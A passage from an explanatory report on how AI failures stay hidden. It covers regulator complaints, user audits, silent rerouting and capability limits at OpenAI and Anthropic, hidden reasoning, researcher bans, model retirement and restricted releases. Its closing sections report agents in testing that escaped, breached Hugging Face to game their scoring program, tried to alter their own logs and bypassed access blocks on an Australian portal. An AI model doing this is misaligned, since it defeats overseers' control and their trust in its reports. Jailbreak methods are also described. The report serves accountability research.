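Complaints to a regulator include cases that never made the news. The technology site Gizmodo requested complaints about Grok from the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, under freedom of information law. The agency had 873 that mentioned the chatbot and released 153, with personal details removed (Novak, 2026, *‘I Want Everything Completely Uncensored’*). Many were about difficulty cancelling a subscription or new limits on use. One alleged that Grok had produced disturbing images without being asked, including of a child being harmed.

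Gizmodo could not verify the complaints individually, though Novak argues that they are useful because patterns appear. The patterns are more convincing for billing than for Grok's behaviour. Several people who independently describe the same trouble cancelling are probably right. But one complainant claimed that a settings feature was broken because Grok had "admitted" it, and a chatbot's account of its own faults is weak evidence. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the 153 released complaints resemble the other 720.

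User-audit tools give people a structured way to search for faults. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one for image generators. Users compare the pictures from two prompts side by side, see what other testers have found, write a report in a standard form, and discuss and verify one another's reports. In a trial with an early prototype, one participant asked for "An African man and his car", suspected a bias in the objects shown with the man, and tried variations that placed him in the United States and in Africa. The tool supports the kind of everyday auditing that exposed Twitter's image cropping. In a later three-week study, 45 people used the finished tool to test the image generator Stable Diffusion. Industry practitioners who reviewed the results found them useful and could imagine adding the tool to their own work.

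The tool suits the car example better than a complaints form does, because it encourages people to compare answers even when none looks wrong. But 45 volunteers would each have to collect more than 400 answers to reach 19,600, and somebody would still have to think of testing car advice. Most early participants did not draw on their own experience until the researchers told them to, which suggests volunteers need guidance even to look for faults they are well placed to notice.

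AI assistants can run more tests, but people may not check their work closely. Park and colleagues found that their assistants broadened the range of attacks people tried on shopping chatbots, but that the testers often accepted the assistants' judgements and draft reports with little change. If an assistant has the same blind spot as the chatbot, the testers may not catch it.

Usage logs are the only source on the list that includes conversations nobody chose to share. Anthropic's Clio groups similar conversations from a large batch of chats with its chatbot Claude and has Claude label each group, so that staff can discover uses they had not thought to look for. OpenAI used its own records to estimate how many users were in crisis and to trace ChatGPT's mentions of goblins to one of its personalities. Dai and colleagues note that Clio would reveal different things from a reporting system,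 because a list of what people talk about doesn't show which answers they found harmful.

Developers have a good reason not to publish the logs, which contain medical worries, family quarrels and confessions like Adam Raine's. But keeping them private also lets a developer decide what to study in them and which results to publish. An outsider who doubted OpenAI's figure of 0.15% would need OpenAI's permission or a court order to check it.

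## Answers rerouted or weakened without notice

The push towards new cars in the invented example was unintended, but companies also change answers on purpose and do not always tell users. In September 2025 OpenAI began sending some ChatGPT messages to a stricter model without showing a notice. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which was designed to give weaker help with one kind of work without showing users that it was doing so. Users discovered the rerouting by inspecting ChatGPT's technical data, and they learned of the weakened help from a 319-page document in which Anthropic had described it.

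### ChatGPT's stricter model

OpenAI announced a routing system for moments of "acute distress" on September 2, 2025, the month after Adam Raine's parents sued the company. On September 27 a user on X showed that ChatGPT was passing messages to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. The evidence was technical data from the conversations, including a field that names the model behind each reply.

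The next day, *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, by a pseudonymous user, Lex (2025), examined 48 exchanges with ChatGPT. Lex had given the chatbot a persona called Nexus. The request "Distil that last reply for me" stayed with GPT-5, but "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to the safety model. So did a question about how Nexus's opinion differed from the language model's.

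The data field is good evidence that ChatGPT switched models, because it doesn't depend on a user's feeling that the chatbot had turned cold. The Decoder reported that others had confirmed similar switches, and that there seemed to be a second hidden model for requests that might be illegal. The evidence for Lex's account of what triggers a switch is weaker. It comes from one person's conversations with a named persona, and the two requests may have followed different replies, so the earlier text could also have affected the switch. Lex also went too far in calling the router undisclosed, since OpenAI had announced it, though without saying how widely it applied.

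Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded on X to "the strong reactions to 4o responses". He wrote that OpenAI had started testing a system that switched models for individual messages on "sensitive and emotional topics" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). That category is much broader than acute distress. A widow who mentions her late husband while asking for a recipe has touched on an emotional topic, but she is probably not in danger.

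Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* that paying users could not turn the routing off and had trouble telling when it happened. One of them called the model menu "basically UI theater". In *Complaints about secretly switching models*, an undated thread on OpenAI's forum, a user objected that the screen still displayed "GPT-4o" after the system had moved to GPT-5. The reply was that the ChatGPT team does not monitor that forum.

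Turley promised that "ChatGPT will tell you which model is active when asked", and OpenAI repeated the promise in October. This kind of notice reaches only users who already suspect a switch, and it may mislead them, because the question "Which model are you?" may go to a different model from the one that wrote the suspicious reply. In Lex's data, questions about the chatbot's own nature were among those that triggered a switch. Nobody can now repeat the tests on GPT-4o, because OpenAI has since withdrawn it from ChatGPT.

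### A safeguard that users could not see

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, runs on the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, a version reserved for vetted partners. Because Fable 5 is open to everyone, it has extra safeguards. Classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In its launch post, Anthropic listed these subjects and promised to tell users whenever the weaker model answered.

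The system card described another safeguard that the launch post left out. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the day after the release, reproduces the original wording of section 1.5, which covered requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as help with building the systems that train large language models or designing AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively, and the safeguard would "not be visible to the user".

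Anthropic named several ways to weaken an answer. One was to change the prompt before it reached the model. Another was to use *steering vectors*, numbers added to a model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. A third was *parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, retraining that changes or adds only a small number of parameters. Any of these methods creates a *silent safeguard*, a restriction that weakens a model's answers on some subjects without showing it.

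Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equal precautions. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but it wanted a technical barrier against people who would ignore the ban. It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, though outsiders could not check these figures. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists Fable 5 at twice the price of Opus 4.8, so customers whose requests the safeguard caught would have paid the higher price for answers that Anthropic had deliberately made worse.

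### Who found it, and how

Readers found the safeguard quickly. In a thread titled *System Card* on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, a user quoted the passage describing it 52 minutes after another user posted the document. Willison (2026) credited Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to it. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported a major backlash within hours of the release, centred on that paragraph.

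Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports instead that researchers noticed something odd when they used Fable 5, and that the model's documentation did not mention the restriction. The claim about the documentation is wrong, because the system card included a paragraph on the restriction on the first day. The claim about what researchers noticed is doubtful, since the article describes no test and misdescribes the fault as a quiet switch to a lesser model, which the paragraph expressly ruled out. Someone may well have received a disappointing answer that afternoon, but the documented complaints began as responses to the paragraph.

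Other reports also got details wrong. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, traced the discovery to the system card but likewise described a switch to a less capable model. Punto Informatico's *Fable 5 peggiorava le risposte senza avvisare, Anthropic si scusa* reported that the safeguard targeted distillation, for which Fable 5 already showed a notice. Readers can no longer correct such errors from the original document, because Anthropic has revised its *System Card* (2026). The list of changes discloses that the company replaced the safeguard and its description, but the original wording is available only in copies that other people kept.

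Anthropic changed the policy late on Wednesday, June 10, the day after the release, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance right," the company said in a statement. Claude's apps now send flagged requests to the latest Opus model and show a notice. Programs that use Fable 5 through the API get a refusal and a reason, unless the developer has chosen automatic fallback.

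The restriction itself remains, and Anthropic told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it was also meant to keep foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their own chips. Some critics wanted it removed. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred no such refusals, and *Behold Mythos!* compared the restriction to Microsoft forbidding developers to write rival programs on Windows. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons for the restriction and that only applying it silently was a serious mistake.

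### Why a company might keep a restriction silent

Attackers can learn from a visible refusal. Britain's AI Security Institute has published boundary-point jailbreaking, a method that repeatedly rewrites a prompt according to whether Anthropic's classifiers flag it. It works because each attempt gets a clear yes or no. If the only sign of failure is a slightly worse design for a training system, the attacker has to judge the quality of every answer, which is slow and uncertain.

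A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* doubted that silently weakening answers would stop a Chinese laboratory, which could learn to recognise the weak answers by studying the patterns for a few hours. Another replied that somebody who had never seen the full model's work would have nothing to compare them with. The reply is persuasive for a few hours of study but less so for a few months, because a laboratory can run the code Fable 5 writes and measure how well it performs. The laboratory might then stop trusting Fable 5 on the subject, but it would still not have got the help Anthropic wanted to withhold.

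If not telling users is so effective, one might expect Anthropic to do the same for cyberattacks and biological weapons, which look more urgent. The essay raises this question but doesn't answer it. Part of the answer may be that not telling users is more dangerous in those areas. A hospital engineer who asks Fable 5 to look for flaws in her software, and gets a deliberately poor search without being told, may conclude that the software is safe.

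Anthropic's explanation, which Willison quotes in full, was mainly about speed and accuracy. It said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. With an invisible safeguard, the company could target requests more narrowly and release the model sooner, "with very few false positives" (harmless requests that the safeguard treats as forbidden). When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned that users might see more false positives.

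This trade-off depends on how many mistakes each safeguard makes and how much harm each mistake does. As an invented example, suppose the silent safeguard weakens 300 requests per million, 240 of them rightly and 60 wrongly. A visible safeguard broad enough to withstand probing might flag 3,000, including the same 240, and so make 2,760 mistakes. The silent version is then better unless a hidden mistake does more than 46 times as much harm as an open one. A hidden mistake probably doesn't do that much harm to a student with a passing question about chips, but a researcher who spends a week training a model on quietly flawed code could easily lose 46 times as much as one who learns at once that Opus 4.8 is answering.

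For ChatGPT, the best argument for silence is different, and OpenAI did not make it publicly. Someone who writes about a bereavement and then reads that the system has classed the message as sensitive may feel rebuked or stop writing. Lex's complaint supports this worry, because Lex resented the implication that everyone the router moved was a potential crisis case. But a notice could just name the model behind each reply, which would tell users about the switch without giving a reason or judging what they wrote.

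### What silence costs

Users can't report a mistake they can't see. The Understanding AI article reports that the biology safeguard moved its author to the weaker model when he asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" on June 10. He could see that this was absurd, and he published it. Fable 5 soon answered the same question normally. One example can't show that complaints caused the repair, but Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes several weeks of work to narrow the safeguard, with feedback from experts inside and outside the company. Experts could have advised on a silent safeguard too, but users could not have reported the harmless questions it caught.

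Users may not be able to detect a switch from the quality of an answer either. After Anthropic made the safeguard visible, another commenter on the essay was checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper when he saw a notice that he had been moved to Opus 4.8. He wrote that the work was good and that he would not have known about the switch without the notice. He was apparently checking a published paper, which is very different from building a rival to Claude.

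A silent restriction can also widen without users knowing. According to the essay, users might see a general decline in Fable 5's answers but could not tell whether a wider safeguard or an unrelated fault had caused it. Anthropic's terms of service would have allowed a very wide safeguard, since they forbid using Claude to train any AI model that competes with its services. There is no evidence that Anthropic planned to widen it. OpenAI did widen the stated scope of ChatGPT's rerouting, from acute distress on September 2 to sensitive and emotional topics on September 28, and gave the broader description only after users had found the switches.

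The loss of trust extends well beyond the requests a safeguard affects. Suppose 5% of Fable 5's answers are poor for ordinary reasons. In 10,000 requests from the general public, that makes 500 poor answers, while the safeguard weakens only about three (0.03%), so a user who gets a poor answer has little reason to suspect the safeguard. Now suppose it weakens 1% of the answers given to a researcher who trains language models. She gets about five ordinary poor answers for each weakened one, so about one in six of her poor answers is deliberate, and she can't tell which. All these figures except the 0.03% are invented, but this difference in exposure is why researchers were so much angrier than everyone else.

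Some people stopped trusting Fable 5 before its safeguard had affected them. The essay reports that almost none of its author's friends in AI safety research could work out whether their projects would trigger the safeguard, so they were very reluctant to use the model. A safeguard meant to slow down careless developers may have put off some careful ones. Goldman reported that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, told his followers that the safeguard made more credible the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs".

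### If Anthropic had left the paragraph out

Users would probably have taken a long time to discover the silent safeguard. The data field that exposed ChatGPT's router would not have revealed it, because the model answering really was Fable 5. Users also had no earlier version to compare it with, because Fable 5 had the safeguard from the first day. Goldman recalls that earlier in 2026 developers had complained that quiet changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, made it worse. Those developers knew how the tool had worked before.

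A systematic test would have faced the same obstacle. Suppose Fable 5 at full strength solved 60% of a set of problems in training large models, and the safeguard cut this to 50%. By the formula used for the car advice, a tester would need about 385 problems for each version. A university could manage that, but none had the full-strength version. A partner with Mythos 5 might have compared it with Fable 5, if its copy lacked the safeguard. Everyone else could only have compared Fable 5 with other models. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 solved 80% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a standard programming test, against 69.2% for Opus 4.8. A tester might have grown suspicious if that lead had vanished only on problems in training large models, but models often improve more at some tasks than at others.

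Side effects might have revealed the silent safeguard to users. Anthropic, which studies whether its models may have experiences that matter morally, disclosed that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of apparent distress in Mythos 5. Those measurements can't settle whether the model felt anything. But a user who saw such failures only in her work on training systems could have published that odd pattern. Anthropic found no increase in either problem in the version it launched, so it had removed this clue along with the apparent distress.

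Employees could also have exposed the policy. The essay's author guessed that staff had argued fiercely about it, given Anthropic's reputation for open internal debate. Until one of them spoke to a reporter, the company could have answered any complaint about a bad answer by saying that language models make mistakes, which is true and would have explained the answer just as well.

Anthropic faced an outcry over a measure that it had at least disclosed in its system card. A competitor that did the same thing without disclosing it would have faced no outcry that week, which may discourage other developers from disclosing such measures. But disclosure let critics quote the policy exactly, and Anthropic made the safeguard visible the next day. A leak six months later would have been much harder to apologise for. Willison believed that this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions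 of this kind. Customers would have had almost no way of discovering whether any developer had used them before without an announcement.

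## Hidden reasoning, account bans and limited releases

After June 10, users of Fable 5 could see its restriction on AI research, but even a visible restriction may reduce what outsiders can learn. Companies also openly withhold a model's reasoning, close accounts, retire old models and reserve their strongest systems for a few organisations. They have respectable reasons for all of these measures, so it helps to ask whether each one makes failures rarer, harder to see, or both.

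In the formula for published cases, *N* × *f* is the number of failures and *r* × *c* is the share of them that reach the public. A measure can lower either, and outsiders can't tell which from the number of published cases alone. They need evidence that the measure hasn't affected, such as the company's logs or a copy of the old system. A measure can also hide the cause of a failure that remains visible.

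Bing's five-turn limit made the chatbot's failures both rarer and harder to see. That was probably a good trade-off for a few weeks, but if Microsoft had made the limit permanent, it could have left the model unrepaired without anyone outside the company noticing.

### Reasoning that customers pay for but can't read

When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, it showed ChatGPT users only a summary of the model's reasoning. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, found it frustrating that OpenAI billed API users for the reasoning by the token (a word or piece of a word) without letting them read it.

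In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI cited forbidden content and competition as reasons for hiding the model's raw reasoning, but it also gave a less obvious one. The reasoning might let the company "read the mind" of the model and, for example, look for signs that it was manipulating the user. That works only if the model writes freely, so OpenAI could not train the reasoning to follow the rules for answers. The company acknowledged that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages.

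The monitoring argument is a good reason not to train a model to tidy up its reasoning, but only an indirect reason to hide that reasoning, since OpenAI could have shown the raw text with a warning. People would probably then have posted the most alarming passages, and the company would have been tempted to train them away, which would have made the text less useful as evidence for monitoring. Hiding the text preserves that evidence, but only the company can read it.

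Some users who asked o1 about its reasoning soon received emails. PC Gamer, relaying a report by Ars Technica, quoted one that began "Please halt this activity" and warned that further violations could cost the user access to the model. One user claimed that the words "reasoning trace" were enough to trigger a warning. Lodhi's *OpenAI Threatens People Who Try to Probe New ChatGPT Models* reports that Marco Figueroa of Mozilla was among those warned.

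In March 2026 OpenAI launched a Safety Bug Bounty, which rewards outsiders for reporting certain faults. It accepts reports of answers that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning. OpenAI may now reward a discovery that might have brought a warning in 2024, but it still regards the reasoning as its own property and presumably uses the reports to stop the leaks. Developers of *open-weight* models publish the model file, so anyone who runs DeepSeek-R1, for example, on their own computers can read everything it writes, including the reasoning.

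Hiding the reasoning makes the causes of wrong answers harder for outsiders to see, but it doesn't make wrong answers rarer unless OpenAI's private monitoring leads to a repair. If a chatbot recommends ten times the right dose of paracetamol, the raw reasoning might show that it misplaced a decimal point or misread a web page. That clue may be less reliable than it appears, though, because the reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. OpenAI's own argument assumes that it does, a property called "faithfulness".

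### Terms of service and banned accounts

Unlike many social media posts, a person's conversations with a chatbot aren't visible to strangers, and most of the leading chatbots required an account when researchers began to worry about access. A company that closes a researcher's account therefore removes someone who could observe the chatbot's failures and report them.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that companies' terms of service, written to deter malicious users, also forbid much of the research that exposes faults. They knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. They described the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author, who had worked with Gary Marcus to show what the two called a "visual plagiarism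 problem" in Midjourney's image generator. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation.

The threat of suspension may matter more than the suspensions themselves. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers chose milder faults to study, delayed their work or shared their findings only with close contacts. They base this on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, who had an interest in better protection. But this evidence also leaves out anyone the rules had discouraged from doing the research at all.

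The paper proposed that companies make two commitments. The first, a *legal safe harbour*, is a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow set rules, such as avoiding harm to users, reporting a flaw promptly and usually keeping its details private for up to 90 days. The company would not be the sole judge of good faith, although Meta and Anthropic reserved that power for themselves at the time. Researchers had some reason to fear legal action. When the New York Times sued OpenAI, OpenAI tried to have the case dismissed partly by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

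A *technical safe harbour* is a promise not to suspend such researchers' accounts. One objection is that attackers would call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what people do, which somebody can check afterwards. Checking afterwards works better for lawsuits than for suspensions, since an attacker with a protected account may already have what he wanted by then. Their better answer for accounts is to let universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for their conduct.

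#### What companies have adopted

OpenAI read an early draft of the proposal and extended its legal protection to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues thought it unclear what these terms covered. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other firms, published a voluntary safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if others sue them. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* named no AI developer that had adopted it, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic responded to CyberScoop's request for comment.

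AI companies' terms of use remain strict. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) compared the terms of five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. All five prohibited abuse of the platform, and these rules often covered bypassing safeguards and evading bans.

The big developers prefer to run their own programmes. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI chooses the members of its red-team network, commissions their work and may give some of them as little as five to ten hours a year. Its Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to harm. Attacks that hijack a user's AI agent must work at least half the time to qualify. An attack that works one time in five would not, even though someone who tried it on 1,000 people could expect to hijack 200 agents.

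OpenAI takes jailbreaks for biological weapons more seriously. In 2026 it turned a temporary bounty for them into a permanent, private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Anthropic asks researchers to notify it before they publish a vulnerability, though it says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. Secrecy is sensible while a dangerous flaw is unfixed, but if a programme never allows publication, outsiders can't tell how many flaws researchers reported or how long the company took to fix them.

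#### Eleven million bans

According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about one appeal in ten. It did not report how many of the banned accounts belonged to researchers.

These figures don't show how many bans were mistaken, because most banned users never appealed. If the success rate of appeals applied to every ban, about 1.2 million would have been wrong. That is almost certainly too high, since someone who has opened a thousand fake accounts has little reason to appeal. But some wrongly banned users surely gave up or opened a new account, so 42,000 is probably too low.

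Account bans make deliberate misuse rarer, at least until the banned user opens another account. They also make failures that users provoke on purpose harder to see, because the people most likely to find them are also the most likely to break the terms of service. Ordinary faults, such as a wrong drug dose or an invented court case, remain about as common and as visible as before.

### Models that nobody can question again

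Developers retire old models because running them takes up computers that could run newer models. Retiring a model can also be a good way to end a fault, as when OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. But once a model is gone, nobody outside the company can reproduce its failures or disprove invented ones.

Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, searched the summaries of medical papers published between 2022 and March 2026 for the 50 most frequently used models, and found 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers. In 42% of these mentions, the developer had retired the model by the time the paper appeared or had scheduled its retirement within two years of publication. A third of the 172 papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out after Anthropic had retired it. OpenAI had scheduled GPT-4, the model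 with the most mentions, for retirement on October 23, 2026.

Wolfrath and colleagues left out papers that named only "ChatGPT" or "Claude", because nobody could tell which model those papers had tested. Many screenshots have the same weakness. A user who doesn't record the version may later be unable to show which model produced the answer, even if the developer still offers that model.

Retirement can also make it impossible to find out why something went wrong. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) tested eight models through one commercial provider to see whether they gave consistent results when asked the same thing repeatedly. Within ten weeks the provider withdrew four of them. A ninth model, from DeepSeek, had returned no usable results. Sarkar later suspected that the testing software had stopped waiting too soon, but could no longer check because the provider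 had retired that model too. These were open-weight models, so someone with powerful enough computers could run them elsewhere, though the results might differ.

GPT-4o, the model Wan Bowen had consulted about her medication, was still available through the API in July 2026, according to Wolfrath and colleagues' list. A researcher could therefore ask it her questions, but without ChatGPT's own instructions or anything it had stored about her.

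Retiring a model may not make a failure rarer, because the replacement may have inherited the fault. To find out, a tester would need to ask both models the same questions. Developers could make this possible by keeping retired models available to researchers for a few years, at a small fraction of the cost of serving the public.

### Systems that only a few people may use

Anthropic reserved Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners because it considered the unrestricted model dangerous. It judged that, without safeguards, the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" in chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for help with novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. If Anthropic was right about the danger, it had a strong reason to limit access.

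A limited release works mainly by reducing *N*, the number of conversations. Suppose a fault occurs once in a million conversations. A product with 100 million conversations a week would show it to 100 people every week, while the same model with 100,000 conversations a week would show it to one person every ten weeks. Approved users are probably better than the public at recognising a fault, but a single odd answer every ten weeks looks like an accident. An engineer who sees one can't search social media for others like it, and her contract may forbid her to ask about it.

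Limited release reduces the number of failures because fewer people use the system, but it doesn't make the model more reliable in each conversation. Outsiders learn almost nothing about how often the model fails, and they can't check the developer's own measurements. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored between 84% and 93% on ProgramBench, a programming test, compared with 79% to 88% for Opus 4.8. Outsiders can run the test on Opus 4.8 but not on Mythos 5, and they can't use Fable 5 as a substitute because its classifiers block the tasks.

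### Two scores for one model

Testers had similar trouble with other benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for comparing models. Fable 5's classifiers flagged many of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond as possible requests for dangerous help in biology or chemistry.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* explains that the testing company turned on the API's fallback to Opus 4.8 because refusals were so frequent. Vals AI then published a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a wrong answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond with the fallback and 55.56% without it, falling from second place to 94th. The drop reflects refusals rather than weaker ability in science.

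The two scores reveal roughly how many questions the classifiers blocked, assuming that Fable 5's own answers were the same in both calculations. The difference of 37.62 points comes from questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly in Fable 5's place, so the classifiers must have blocked at least 37.62% of the test. They can't have blocked more than 44.44%, because Fable 5 itself answered 55.56% correctly. On the questions it did answer, its accuracy was therefore at least

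55.56 ÷ (100 − 37.62) ≈ 89%

and possibly as high as 100%. That is a wide range for a test on which the best models differ by a point or two. Outsiders would need the results question by question to narrow it, and even then they would know nothing about Fable 5's accuracy on the blocked questions.

Most other scores changed much less. Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because few of its tasks triggered the classifiers. Artificial Analysis (2026), another testing company, found that Opus 4.8 stepped in on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, while Anthropic had put the figure at under 5% of sessions. Both numbers could be right, since graduate-level science questions are more common in benchmarks than in ordinary use.

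Some testers had to do extra work to learn which model had answered. In Claude Code, the switch to Opus 4.8 appeared in a separate log, not in the answer. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic required every user of the model to let the company keep prompts and answers for 30 days. The foundation did not want to hand over its secret questions.

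Outsiders can study safeguards that are visible. In September 2026 Vals AI reported that refusals were still frequent in Fable 5.1, the next version. The model scored 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work on a computer's command line, but 79.03% if tasks that another model had helped with counted as failures. LatchBio ran its own biology tests on Fable 5.1 and found that, on most of its benchmarks, most refusals came after the model had begun to analyse the data. A customer could lose several steps of work to such a refusal, but she would know that it had happened.

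By Anthropic's own measurements, Fable 5's visible safeguards made dangerous help rarer. The model performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests because Opus 4.8 was answering in its place. The safeguards also hid how the stronger model behaves on the blocked subjects, including any mistakes that Anthropic's staff and partners might encounter when they use Mythos 5. Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time, so a score from an outside evaluation may be out of date within weeks.

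On questions like those in GPQA Diamond, a university should expect Fable 5 to score about 55.56% if the university's software has no fallback, and about 93.18% if the fallback is set up. A government can't use either score to judge how much Mythos 5 knows about biology.

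## Incidents that no chatbot user could have seen

In a limited release, a few customers might notice a fault, but a model in training or testing has no customers. In 2026 several such models, running as agents, got into strangers' computer systems.

ChatGPT's users could not have noticed the best-known of these incidents, the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the attack did not affect its products or its customers' data. Even careful users could not have predicted the attack from the chatbot's behaviour. OpenAI later measured how often a model broke into infrastructure during the same hacking test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's software and system prompt.

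### Hugging Face noticed first

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for people to download. Between July 11 and 13, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a hacking test inside OpenAI compromised part of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's own monitoring flagged the intrusion. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company reported that it had informed law enforcement and that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack, but that it did not know which model the agent used.

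Investigators at Hugging Face, the victim, sent the attacker's commands to commercial AI models for analysis, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own computers, and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours.

On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, an alert about odd activity on OpenAI's internal systems started an investigation, and on July 20 OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files their agents had left behind. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. On July 21, eight days after the attack ended, OpenAI (2026)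 announced that its own models were responsible.

OpenAI spoke within a day of finding the link. It is hard to give the company full credit, because Hugging Face already had a clue pointing to OpenAI and had gone to the authorities, so a denial would probably have failed. In its favour, though, OpenAI approached Hugging Face about the credentials before hearing about the server name.

OpenAI's record before the attack is worse. On May 26 an internal team saw agents exchanging messages through a shared service and reaching the internet without permission. Staff traced the activity behind a June 27 monitoring alert to the hacking test but advised that the test did not have to stop. After another alert on July 5, OpenAI found that agents had taken over a copy of the shared service, and it shut that copy down. It resumed its cyber tests on July 7, and agents reached the internet again the next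 day.

People outside OpenAI learned these dates from the company's own report of August 26, three months after the first sign. OpenAI conceded in it that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Lawyers have since used what OpenAI admitted, as they did with the flattering update to GPT-4o. In November 2026 the California Attorney General's Office accused OpenAI of having "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped (*Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*).

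The two accounts differ about how OpenAI found out. According to the complaint, OpenAI itself has said that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to OpenAI's report, it found out through its own alert of July 19 and its own search of the files. Both companies' files could settle this, but ChatGPT users have no evidence to add.

### What the outside evaluators could check

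OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. METR measures what AI systems can do and how they might become dangerous, and Redwood works on keeping untrustworthy AI under control. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the two organisations received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, which OpenAI does not show its customers.

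This access changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI's report describes agents that went looking for the test's solutions online. METR and Redwood found that the agents had already worked out how to produce an answer to any task, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring program worked, so that they could pass off their answers as honestly obtained. The agents also tried to alter the logs of their own actions, which goes beyond cheating on a test because investigators need those logs as evidence. OpenAI's report also mentions attempts to trick the evaluator, so the accounts differ mainly in which motive they put first.

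OpenAI limited the review to July 7 to 13. The warnings of May 26, June 27 and July 5 all came before those dates, so the independent report could cover a good deal about why the agents attacked but very little about what OpenAI already knew. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) lists further limits that METR acknowledged: the records were very large, some activity was missing from them, and the investigators used AI agents to help read them.

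Hugging Face published a post-mortem on July 29, four weeks before OpenAI did. Its post-mortem included lines of code and data from its own systems. Forlini found OpenAI's version notably less technical and pointed out that it omitted the prompt OpenAI had given the agents. But Hugging Face's records of the attack began only when the attacker reached its systems, so it could not have discovered what happened inside OpenAI in May.

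### A breach that the victim missed

On June 18 an internal OpenAI agent, asked to research public spending on medicine, bypassed blocks on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened files that were not public. Services Australia, which runs the portal, did not notice, and OpenAI noticed only when it reviewed billions of training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack.

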